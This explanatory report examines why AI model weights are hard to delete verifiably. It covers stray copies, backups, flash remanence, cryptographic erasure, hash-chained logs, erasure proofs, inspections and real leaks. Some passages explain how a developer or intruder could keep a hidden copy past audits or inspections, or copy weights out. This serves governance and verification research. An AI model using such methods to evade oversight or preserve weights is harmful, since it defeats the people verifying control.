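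Saving a checkpoint once can leave copies in several places. Network storage is often slow, so *What Broke & Why* advises engineers to write to a fast local drive first and copy the file to the network in the background. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, keeps checkpoints in the memory and on the drives of its training machines, with backups on other machines in the cluster. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that, in a test, saving this way after every training step reduced training speed by less than 1%. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system that adds a slower remote store for full checkpoints. These arrangements make recovery faster, but a faulty machine may be sent for repair with part of a checkpoint still on its drives.

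Engineers also make copies by accident. Training software often runs inside a container, an isolated environment with its own file system. *What Broke & Why* warns that a folder that appears to be on the shared network drive may really be inside the container. In its example, a 152 GB download seems to succeed, but the next container cannot see it. A later run can also start from such a stale copy without anyone noticing. If someone deleted the model from the network drive, this copy would remain until the container was removed.

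### Copies made for testing, service and partners

Many developers finish training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to favour successful attempts. One group of chips runs the model while another updates it, so the second group must continually send new weights to the first. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system that sends about 260 GB of weights to six copies of the running model after every training step.

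Most of these copies exist only in working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, but they can outlast the job that created them. On the Solar Open cluster, some machines read more data at startup than the storage system had sent them, which indicates that data from an earlier session was still in memory.

Small projects create several copies as well. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes training a 2.5-billion-parameter Tamil language model for six days on a rented machine. A second machine fetched the newest checkpoint about every two hours, and another program archived one every 10,000 steps on a local disk. During the run, the team also converted checkpoints to a different file format for testing. Before training had finished, the weights therefore existed on rented hardware, on the team's own machines and in two formats.

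A full inventory would have to cover at least the following places.

| Where copies arise | What they contain | Why a deletion may miss them |
|---|---|---|
| Training storage | Checkpoints from every stage | There may be hundreds, and the list keeps changing |
| Training machines | Whole or partial checkpoints | Staff replace faulty machines and drives |
| Snapshots and replicas | Everything on a storage system at one moment | Software makes them without anyone asking for a copy of the weights |
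| Off-site backups | Older snapshots, sometimes on tape | Deletion software cannot reach a tape on a shelf |
| Serving machines | The full model, in memory and often on a local drive | Their number rises and falls with demand |
| Cloud partners | The full model, on disks the developer does not control | Partners have backup systems of their own |
| Outside evaluators | Usually nothing, because most test through an interface, but occasionally the files | A project can end before anyone asks for the files back |
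| Compressed and fine-tuned versions | New files with most of the original's abilities | Their names and hashes differ from the original's |

A developer might not run the storage, even during training. Five organisations operated the Solar Open cluster. Upstage developed the model, SK Telecom ran the cloud, VAST Data provided the storage, and two other companies supplied hardware and management software. Upstage could delete a file, but it would depend on the others to tell it what remained on the disks.

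The developer also has to decide whether fine-tuned versions count as the same model. Developers usually build several products from the same trained weights, and each later version contains most of what the earlier one learned. If a developer deletes a model because it has a dangerous ability but keeps a successor trained from the same checkpoint, the successor may still have that ability.

### Why backups outlast a deletion

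Storage systems commonly replicate each file across several disks or data centres, so that a broken disk does not destroy it. Deleting the file normally removes every replica, so replication does not protect against an employee who deletes the wrong file or an intruder who deletes everything. Backups are meant to protect against these events, so they have to preserve deleted files.

Engineers protect stored files from deletion in several ways. Versioning keeps earlier versions of a file, and an ordinary delete command only hides the latest one. Delayed deletion puts the file in a holding area for days or weeks in case the owner changes their mind. Write-once storage blocks any change or deletion until a set date. In its strictest form, this block applies even to administrators, because criminals who break into a company often steal an administrator's password and destroy the backups before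 demanding a ransom. Most organisations also set a retention period, which is how long they keep each backup before reusing the space.

A Google Cloud document last updated in May 2024 describes how these delays add up. After a customer asks for a deletion, Google aims to mark the data within 24 hours. A recovery period of up to 30 days may follow. Removing the data from the systems in daily use generally takes about two months from the request, because most products only mark the space as free and overwrite it later. Google's daily, weekly and monthly backups take longest to clear, and it commits to removing deleted data from all of them within 180 days.

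A developer that deleted its weights from such a service on 1 January might therefore still have a copy in the backups until the end of June. Deletion could also take longer, because Google warns in its general retention policy that maintenance, outages, bugs or failures in its procedures can delay it. The commitment applies only to Google's storage, so it does not cover a checkpoint that an engineer has downloaded to another company's machines.

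Backups made before a deletion still contain the deleted file, which is hard to remove before the backup expires. Google says its backups are typically large snapshots that combine many customers' data. Unless each customer's data has its own encryption key, deleting one model from such a snapshot means rewriting the snapshot or waiting for it to expire.

### What deletion leaves on a disk

When someone deletes a file, the operating system usually removes only the file's entry from an index and marks the space as free. The contents stay where they are until new data replaces them, and recovery software can often find them.

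Overwriting a file erases its data on a traditional hard drive, but it is unreliable on flash memory, which most fast drives use. Flash cells wear out, so the drive's controller spreads writes evenly across them. When a program overwrites a file, the controller puts the new data in fresh cells and marks the old cells to be erased later. Flash drives also contain spare cells that the user cannot reach. NIST's July 2025 public draft guidelines on erasing storage give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which the user can reach only 900 GB. Data may remain in the other 124 GB after the user has overwritten everything they can reach.

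This matters more for small weight files than for large ones. The hidden 124 GB could hold a complete 60 GB file, the size of a 120-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. A 2 TB file would not fit, so someone trying to recover a large model would have to collect fragments from many drives and put them in order. A few missing fragments might not make the model useless, since whoever recovered it could try to repair the damage with further training, but this would need skill and computing power.

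The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US agency whose advice many organisations follow when they dispose of disks. The current edition, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), is the second revision of Special Publication 800-88. It came out in September 2025 and replaced an edition from 2014. The July draft defines three levels of erasure, according to how much effort someone would need to recover the data:

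| Level | What it does | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites all the space the user can reach, or resets the device | Simple recovery through the device's normal interface |
| Purge | Uses methods such as the drive's built-in erase commands, which can also reach hidden areas | The best laboratory techniques, while usually leaving the device reusable |
| Destroy | Melts, burns or otherwise ruins the device | The best laboratory techniques, and the device can never store data again |

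Staff used to overwrite hard drives as many as 39 times, but according to the draft, the repetition adds very little protection. Magnets do not erase flash memory, and shooting a hole through a drive leaves parts of it readable in a laboratory. Under the draft, even shredding is now suitable only for the least sensitive data, because modern devices store so much data in a small area.

Built-in erase commands work better on flash than overwriting does, but the user has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them properly. NIST says the final edition addresses this, and it leaves most technical detail to a separate standard, IEEE 2883. *Storage Security Shake Up*, a slide deck from the storage industry association SNIA, describes a companion guide on sanitising cloud and virtual storage as still in development. A developer that rents its storage therefore lacks detailed guidance on sanitising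 it, and cannot destroy a disk that belongs to its cloud provider and also holds other customers' files.

### Cryptographic erasure

Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted copies unreadable by destroying their key, so the developer does not have to find and wipe each one. It works only if encryption begins before the first checkpoint is written to disk.

The software starts by generating a random key, K, and encrypting the weights, W:

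C = Encrypt(K, W)

Only the encrypted file, C, goes into storage, so every replica, snapshot and backup of it is encrypted as well. The software then encrypts K, the key that decrypts C, with a second key, called a wrapping key, and stores the wrapping key in a specially protected device. To run the model, a machine obtains K, decrypts C and holds the weights, W, in working memory. To erase the model, the developer shuts down those machines and destroys every copy of the wrapping key, along with any unencrypted copy of K. C remains on the disks and tapes, but nobody can turn it back into W.

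The encryption key is typically 256 bits long, which allows about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. A computer trying a billion billion keys a second would need around 10⁵¹ years to find the right one. Destroying the key takes a fraction of a second, however large the file is. Google Cloud uses this method, called cryptographic erasure, in its main file storage service, where data can become unrecoverable while encrypted copies remain in backups. NIST's draft says cryptographic erasure may be the only workable way to purge cloud storage, since customers cannot reach the physical disks.

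Cryptographic erasure fails if a usable key survives. Organisations back up their keys because losing one would make everything encrypted with it unreadable, and some leave a copy with a third party. The draft advises against trusting cryptographic erasure in these cases unless the organisation is highly confident about where every copy of the key went. It also advises caution about encryption done purely in software, because such programs typically store keys in ordinary parts of the disk, where an automatic backup could copy them.

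The developer also has to properly erase the key from wherever it is stored, and a flash device may retain an old copy in its spare cells. The draft includes a sample manufacturer's statement on how a drive handles errors. If the location storing the key is defective, the hypothetical drive tries to rewrite it, continues, and reports success unless something else goes wrong. A developer that relied on that report could believe it had destroyed a key that was still readable.

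Destroying the key has no effect on weights saved without encryption. Any machine running the model has the decrypted weights in memory, and the operating system can write that memory to disk in a crash. An engineer who compresses or converts the model may save the result with a different key or with none. NIST's draft says not to use the method if sensitive data was on the device before encryption began, or if nobody knows whether it was. A developer that starts encrypting partway through a training run therefore has to find the earlier checkpoints and erase them another way.

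Finally, if researchers find a serious weakness in the cipher decades later, anyone who has kept the encrypted file could read the weights. This is unlikely with the ciphers in common use, and by then the model may be of little interest.

### The chance of missing a copy

Suppose a developer has 50 copies of a model and a 1% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy survives is:

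1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

A search that finds 99% of copies on average would therefore fail about two times in five. To reduce the chance of failure to 1%, the developer could miss only about one copy in 5,000.

| Number of copies | 0.1% chance of missing each | 1% chance of missing each | 5% chance of missing each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 23% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

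These percentages are illustrative, since a developer would rarely know its true chance of missing a copy. The assumption that misses are independent is also unrealistic. If a single program is used to delete all 50 copies and has a 1% chance of failing completely, the chance that any copy survives is only 1%, but if one survives, all 50 do. The average number of survivors is half a copy, the same as when each copy has an independent 1% chance of being missed.

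Shared errors do more harm when they hide a copy from every search. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer's records omit a storage system containing a copy, such as an account that a former employee opened. The chance that at least one copy survives then rises from 39% to about 46%. A second, independent search of the known locations would reduce the chance of missing any given copy there from 1% to 0.01%. If the records were complete, this would reduce the chance of a survivor to about 0.5%. With the 10% chance of a forgotten system, it stays above 10% no matter how many times the developer searches the known locations.

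A good inventory of copies addresses this problem, and is much easier to build while people are making the copies than afterwards. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of the Laguna language models record the full history of every training run, which would give them a starting point. But the same tools let any researcher in the company repeat or adapt a run without help, so the number of files to track can grow quickly. Records of erased disks are less useful by themselves. According to NIST's draft, they show what happened to particular devices, but only complete tracking from the day each device arrives can show whether the organisation has erased them all. Access logs and cryptographic proofs of erasure can provide some further evidence.

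Making fewer copies lowers the chance of failure, as the table shows, and so does encrypting them all with one key. Suppose all 50 copies are encrypted and the key is stored in three places. If the developer has a 1% chance of missing each copy of the key, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If ten unencrypted copies of the weights also exist on serving machines and test systems, the developer has to find 13 things instead of three, and the chance of failure rises to about 12%. Encryption is therefore most useful to a developer that also restricts where its staff can decrypt the weights.

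### A loss without backups

Large collections of data do disappear for good when there is only one copy. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre run by the National Information Resources Service destroyed G-Drive, an online storage system used by 125,000 government officials. The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* quotes an interior ministry official who said the data was "completely lost" and that nobody could restore it. G-Drive was large and slow and, unlike the other systems in the building, had no backup.

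The 858 TB on G-Drive would have been enough space for more than 400 copies of a 2 TB model, but the same fire would have destroyed them all. The Asia Business Daily reported in December that the government had brought all 709 affected systems back into service within 95 days, but restarting a storage service does not recover files that were stored nowhere else.

Some of the officials' work survived because documents sent for approval were also stored in a separate system called Onnara, and the ministry believed it still had all final government reports. The worst losses were in departments such as the Ministry of Personnel Management, whose staff had reportedly kept all their work on G-Drive instead of their own computers. A fire that destroyed a developer's main storage might likewise destroy only the early checkpoints and leave the finished model on serving machines elsewhere.

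Keeping few copies and a single key makes deliberate deletion more reliable, but it also makes an accident more likely to destroy the model permanently. A developer that has promised to preserve a model, as Anthropic has with its publicly released ones, needs backups in several places. Even without such a promise, a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run has good reason to make those backups while the model is in use, and it will have to find them all if it later decides to delete the model.

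## What logs, inspections and cryptographic proofs can show about deletion

A developer that has erased every copy it knows about still has to convince outsiders, such as a regulator or a rival government, that no copies remain. They can't see into its storage, and the claim covers every disk in the world. The developer can show records of what happened to the files or prove that particular machines are now empty. Inspectors can also look for copies themselves.

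### What an audit trail records

An audit trail is a record of who read, copied, moved or deleted a file, and when. A typical entry gives the time, the account, the machine, the file and the action. If the trail starts with the first checkpoint, an auditor can add up the entries:

copies remaining = copies made − copies erased

Suppose a training run saves 523 checkpoints, as the Solar Open run did, and the software writes each one to a local drive and then to network storage. The log should record 1,046 copies and, after a complete deletion, 1,046 matching erasures. If an erasure is missing from the log, the auditor knows which copy to look for. Unlike a nuclear inventory, a log can reveal a theft that leaves the original in place, provided it covers the machine where the copying happened.

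Anyone who steals weights has a reason to edit the log afterwards. Engineers can make such edits visible with a hash chain, in which each entry gets a fingerprint that also depends on the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the hash function. If an intruder changes entry 400 in a log of 1,000, fingerprint 400 no longer matches the entry. Recomputing fingerprint 400 changes the input to fingerprint 401, so the intruder must also recompute every later fingerprint in the log.

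A computer can recalculate those 601 fingerprints in well under a second, so the chain alone does not stop an administrator who controls the whole log from rewriting it. The developer also has to give the newest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. If an auditor receives one every midnight, anyone who later alters or removes an entry from a previous day will produce fingerprints that don't match the auditor's. The current day's entries can still be changed undetected until midnight. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the entries, so the developer can keep the log confidential.

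*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a related technique for treaties, called cryptographic escrow. A state commits to information, such as the location and contents of a sensitive site, without revealing it, and opens parts of it later, on a schedule or when challenged. A developer could similarly commit to its list of checkpoints during training and, after the deletion, open entries that an auditor picks at random. But the sealed information may have been false from the start, and because it is opened later, this could go unnoticed for a long time.

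### What a perfect log misses

A hash chain can show that nobody changed an entry after an outsider received the log's fingerprint, but not that the entry was true or that the log includes everything that happened. A storage system may correctly record that an authorised server loaded the weights, but only the server's own log, if it has one, could show what the server then did with them. A technician who removes a drive from a machine may leave no entry.

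In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) doubts that even tamper-proof logs kept throughout training would be enough to verify deletion. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have drafted proposals for an international halt to advanced AI development. Barnett notes that someone might extract weights through a side channel, which is a physical trace of a computation, such as a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. The developer could do this more easily than an outsider because it has the machines. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". Reconstructing terabytes of weights from such traces would be laborious, and a developer seems likelier to keep a copy by using an unlogged machine, but a government that suspects a rival of cheating would have to consider both.

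How soon someone reads the log also matters. Under the 6-megabit-per-second limit, copying out a 2 TB file takes 30 days, but an intruder who first rounds the weights to 4 bits can copy out the smaller file in about seven and a half. A security team that notices the intruder after two weeks would stop the theft of the full file but not of the smaller one. Over a fast, unrestricted link, either file can be copied out within half an hour, and the log can then only help investigators work out what happened.

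Checking whether the weights were copied out before deletion requires old records. If a company keeps detailed network records for 90 days and then discovers an intruder who arrived 120 days ago, the records of the intruder's first 30 days no longer exist, and nobody can establish whether the weights were copied out during that time. A developer that wants others to believe in a deletion should therefore keep its logs for years after erasing the model. Logging that begins only when someone starts to worry about the model leaves a similar gap, because the weights may already have been copied out by then, as Barnett notes.

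### How a machine can prove that its memory is empty

Computer scientists have devised a stronger kind of evidence for a single device. In a proof of secure erasure, the device shows that its memory no longer holds any earlier data. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, introduced the idea for small sensors that might contain malicious software. The basic protocol has two steps:

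1. The verifier, a trusted computer, sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold, and the device writes them over everything there.
2. Once it has received them all, the device sends the same bits back, and the verifier compares them with the originals.

Random data cannot be compressed, so a device with room for only n bits that correctly returns n random bits must have used all its space to store them and kept nothing else. The device must receive all the bits before returning any, because otherwise it could return each bit as it arrived without storing it.

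Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device reply with a short code calculated from the data and a key. The key is the last bits of the random stream, at least 128 of them. The device can't start the calculation until the key arrives, and by then it must have stored everything else. With an ordinary hash, the device could update the hash as the bits came in and throw the bits away. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds and calculating the code took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the method.

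The proof depends on several assumptions. The verifier must know exactly how much memory the device has, and the hardware must be unmodified. A small part of the memory must be read-only, so that malicious software can't alter the program that carries out the test. The device must also have no outside help during the test. If it can send the random bits to another machine and fetch them back when needed, it can keep its old data and still answer correctly.

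*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the last assumption, but its protocols give a weaker guarantee. The verifier measures how quickly the device answers a series of questions, because fetching an answer from a distant helper takes extra time. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) gives an example with 8 KB of memory and 71 timed questions. If a cheating device may have at most a one in 1,000 chance of passing, the protocol guarantees the erasure of 90% of the memory. That would be of little use for a server with 30 TB of storage, because the other 3 TB could hold a 2 TB model.

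Researchers have tested these protocols mainly on tiny devices. Gil-Pons and colleagues compared seven of them on three microcontrollers, the largest with 440 KB of memory, and found the protocols feasible, though slow devices needed several seconds. A 2 TB file is about 4.5 million times as large as that memory. Filling 1,800 TB of storage with random data over one 10-gigabit link would take nearly 17 days, although a data centre could use many links at once.

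Checking the result would be easier than filling the storage. Perito and Tsudik suggest testing a random sample of blocks, with the following chance of detecting a cheat:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ᵗ

Here f is the fraction of blocks the device did not overwrite, and t is the number of blocks sampled. A 2 TB model hidden in 1,800 TB of storage takes up about 0.11% of it, and a sample of roughly 4,100 blocks would detect it 99% of the time. The same sample size would be enough if both the storage and the hidden data were ten times as large.

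In a data centre, meeting the protocols' assumptions is harder than doing the arithmetic. The verifier may not know the true size of the memory, because flash drives contain spare cells. The protocols are also meant for removing malicious software, and Gil-Pons and colleagues distinguish this from permanent destruction, which has to withstand laboratory recovery. Servers also have fast connections to thousands of other machines that could help them pass the test. If the verifier clears servers one at a time, the developer can keep the weights on server B while server A is tested, copy them to A, and then submit B. To prevent this, the verifier has to test all the machines at once or keep each one disconnected after it passes. Even then, the proof applies only to the machines the developer has presented.

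### Why no exchange of messages can rule out another copy

A better protocol would not remove that last limitation. Suppose two developers each erase a model from a server in exactly the same way, but one of them copied the weights to a separate disk last month and kept it. The verifier receives the same messages from both, so any test based on those messages is equally likely to pass either developer. If it accepts 99% of honest deletions, it also accepts 99% of dishonest ones of this kind. Stronger cryptography would not help, because the dishonest developer does not need to break it.

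Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare encrypting information to locking it in a safe. Returning the safe unopened gives up any chance of reading what is inside, but someone who returns an encrypted file may have kept a copy that they can read once the key becomes available.

This argument applies to everything the developer sends, including logs and proofs of erasure, but not to evidence the verifier gathers independently, such as footage from a camera that has recorded the server room since before training began. Such evidence can make a hidden copy less likely, but how much less depends on what was outside the camera's view.

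### Quantum certified deletion

The argument does not apply to quantum information, because nobody can, in general, copy an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam use this fact to let the holder of an encrypted message prove that they have deleted it. In their scheme, the sender encodes each of a series of random bits in a qubit, the quantum equivalent of a bit, in one of two ways, called bases. Measuring the qubit in the same basis recovers the bit, while measuring it in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the bit.

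The sender encodes some of the bits in the first basis and the rest in the second. A value calculated from the first group masks the message, so nobody can read the message without those bits. The holder does not know which qubits belong to which group. To delete the message, the holder measures every qubit in the second basis and sends the results to the sender as an ordinary string of bits. If the results for the second group match the bits the sender encoded, the holder has almost certainly destroyed the first group and can't read the message even if the key later becomes public.

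A holder who tries to cheat by measuring everything in the first basis learns the masking bits but has to guess the check bits. With 100 check bits and no noise, the chance of guessing them all is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. The full proof also covers cleverer strategies. It relies on an uncertainty relation under which the better a holder can predict the results in one basis, the worse they can predict the results in the other. The scheme tolerates some noise in the equipment, and preparing and measuring the qubits is within reach of current technology.

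Quantum encryption with certified deletion does not help with model weights that already exist as ordinary files. Encrypting them in qubits has no effect on existing copies, and the sender still has the original. The scheme is also secure only if the holder gets the key after the deletion, because someone with both the key and the qubits could read the message and still produce a valid proof. But a company has to decrypt the model to run it, and from then on it has the weights as ordinary data.

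Certified deletion might therefore suit a custodian that stores an encrypted backup and never runs it, but the custodian would have to preserve the qubits for as long as it held the backup, which is much harder than measuring them on arrival. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the method to public-key encryption, in which the sender and holder need not share a secret key beforehand, and suggests using it for data on a quantum cloud server. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes later work by Khurana and Bartusek on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. A host could in principle run a model this way without ever having readable weights, but computing on encrypted data is too slow to be a realistic way to serve a large model.

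### Forgetting training data is a separate problem

A developer may be asked to remove particular training data from a model, for instance when someone wants their personal information deleted. This is called unlearning, and it leaves the developer with a working model. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of an ordinary trained network's outputs can show that the data are gone, because a second network can give identical answers while its inner layers retain everything. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) instead has the developer prove cryptographically that it carried out an agreed unlearning procedure. Such a proof does not cover older checkpoints that still contain the data, so a developer can prove unlearning while keeping the earlier model.

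### What inspectors could look for

Researchers have studied how to find hidden AI mainly for international agreements, under which each government would want to know that the others were not cheating. Harack and colleagues explain that a state can easily prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one may take a lot of evidence. Inspectors therefore usually start from what a state has declared and look for omissions and inconsistencies.

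Inspectors can also use inputs whose total quantity is known. If a state has 100,000 AI chips and can account for the use of 95,000, at most 5,000 of the known chips are available for secret work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres. Given access, inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras at declared sites, but most of the other methods in the study need years of research first. This kind of accounting doesn't work for copies of model weights, because there is no known total to check them against.

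*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. The study covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, not stored copies of weights. The last column of the table applies its proposals to stored copies.

| Layer | What it would observe | Could it reveal a copy on a disk? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | The programs and models that the chips run | Only if someone loads the copy onto a monitored chip |
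| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Only if someone uses the copy on monitored chips |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Physical signs of how hard the chips are working | No, because a disconnected disk uses no power |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | Yes, if someone who knows about it reports it |
| Interviews | What staff know | Yes, if someone who knows about it reveals it |
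| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | Sometimes |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around the first three layers until engineers have made substantial progress. The other three need less preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear, partly because it depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. This is a serious weakness when the violation is a hidden copy, because one person can hide a disk, while a secret training run needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might talk.

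Harack and colleagues consider a whistleblower programme between rival states. Selected employees would regularly travel to a neutral place where they could report violations without fear, perhaps by giving a single yes or no that the organisers would combine with the others' answers. But a government could hide secret work from these employees, choose loyal ones or threaten their families. Harack and colleagues conclude that such programmes can help in open settings like academic research, but not with militaries or secret government projects.

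Inspectors might instead try to find the hardware running a hidden copy. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well this would work for sites of different sizes, measured by the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Size of site | Power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | About 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size |
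| 1,000 chips | About 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 chips | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a satellite study in which an image-classification program found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. They caution that the 10,000-chip limit comes from this one study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume at first that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

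The 25 or so chips needed to run a 2 TB model would draw roughly 25 kilowatts, a quarter of the power of the smallest site in the table. Sales records are of limited help at this scale. By one count, there are 20.2 million leading AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million untraced. A million chips would be enough to run about 40,000 copies of a 2 TB model.

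Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because they could not confirm a deletion afterwards. If a developer trained one anyway, Barnett would have inspectors monitor what the developer runs on its chips and keep watching for weights leaving its systems. This argument for watching a developer after a deletion holds even for people who do not share Barnett's view of how dangerous such models would be.

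### How much a clean inspection should reassure

An inspection that finds nothing is still evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, shows how much. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has a hidden copy. The inspection would find such a copy half the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 developers in this position, 100 have a hidden copy and 900 do not. The inspection catches 50 of the 100. Among the 950 that pass, 50 still have a copy, so the remaining chance is 50/950, or about 5.3%. In general:

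remaining chance = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Here p is the chance before the inspection and d is the chance that the inspection would find a copy if there were one.

| Chance of a hidden copy beforehand | Inspection finds 10% of copies | Inspection finds 50% | Inspection finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9.1% |

The estimated chance, before an inspection, that a hidden copy exists matters as much as the quality of the inspection. An unbroken log that begins with the first checkpoint might justify a starting estimate of 1%, while the late discovery of an intruder might justify 50%. In the second case, if an inspection that would detect a hidden copy nine times out of ten finds nothing, the chance that one exists is still about one in eleven. These starting estimates are judgements, and a government that distrusts a rival will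 choose a higher one than the rival thinks fair.

Further inspections help if they are independent of the first. If the starting chance that a copy remains is 10% and each inspection has a 50% chance of finding it, a second clean result lowers the chance that one remains to 2.7%, and it takes seven clean results to get below 0.1%. Harack and colleagues make a similar calculation for combined safeguards. If a cheat has a 20% chance of evading one safeguard and a 5% chance of evading another, the chance of evading both is 1%, as long as the two are independent.

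Repeated inspections often miss the same hidden copies. Suppose an inspection misses half of all copies because they are in places inspectors can't enter, such as private homes or military bases. As with a developer's repeated searches of its known storage, a hundred further inspections would leave the chance that a copy remains at 5.3%. Power meters and network taps would not lower that chance either if the copy is on a disconnected disk. To lower it, inspectors would need access to those places or information from someone who knows what is there.

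## Attempts to withdraw weights after a release or leak, and designs for revocable weights

After a leak or a public release, copies of a model can be found without inspectors because people post links to them openly. Developers have tried to withdraw these copies by sending takedown notices and deleting their own download pages, but in four well-known cases from 2023 and 2024, the model stayed available. Some researchers have responded by designing weights that stop working when the owner withdraws permission. Others try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model so that copies that can't be recalled do less harm.

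### Leaks and withdrawals in 2023 and 2024

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a noncommercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a link to the full package on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others. No central server needs to hold the file, so a company trying to stop the sharing has to reach every participant. CyberScoop reported that several torrents soon offered the model. One person asked Meta to add a torrent link to the company's page on the software site GitHub.

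Meta sent takedown requests to sites where users had posted LLaMA. In response to a notice dated 20 March (Meta, 2023), GitHub removed a network of 403 repositories, which consisted of a project that helped people download the weights, along with other users' copies of that project. The removal closed a convenient route to the files but did not affect the torrents. The legal basis was also open to dispute. Meta relied on copyright, but some users objected that weights are produced by an algorithm and contain no creative expression for copyright to protect. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for general download.

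A model made by Mistral, a French AI company, leaked through a customer. VentureBeat reported that on or about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted the files of "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that the model was his company's, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2.

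Mistral does not seem to have tried to get the leaked model back. According to Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* (2024), Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". The files were still up when VentureBeat published its article. The leaked version carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace where a file came from. Tracing the leak might help Mistral choose its customers more carefully or sue one of them, but it would not recover the copies strangers already had. The leaked version was also quantised, so its hash would not have matched the original's.

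Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, a language model that its researchers released on 15 April 2024 and deleted from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. In an apology that Android Authority reproduced, they said they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required check for offensive or harmful output. Several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to the same two sites. 404 Media concluded that nobody could effectively remove it from the internet. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had put WizardLM-2 online almost as quickly as Microsoft withdrew it. It kept the model available under an "experimental" label and published toxicity test results for it.

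Microsoft had little legal basis for demanding that others delete the model, because it had published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives everyone lasting permission to copy and share them. Even without that licence, a model can become impossible to withdraw after a few hours online. Suppose 500 people download a model before the developer deletes the page, and each has an independent 1% chance of uploading it again. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. With only 50 downloads, it would be about 61%. These figures may be too high, since a model that suddenly disappears attracts people who want to preserve it.

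The AI company Runway took down the original Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, nearly two years after the model's release in 2022. In a notice, the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai dates the removal to August 2024 and advises people to use another copy. Runway's reason is unclear. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes the model as particularly implicated in the production of child sexual abuse imagery, but the headline raises this only as a possible reason for the removal.

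Volunteers replaced the missing page. One user, ZXC172, labelled a copy as an "archival re-upload". Another copy, listed on Hugging Face's *SD v1.5 community* page, has shown 2.36 million downloads, a count that normally covers a single month. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's old address stopped working until someone updated the address. A developer or website can deter casual users by taking a model down, but anyone who looks for it can still find it.

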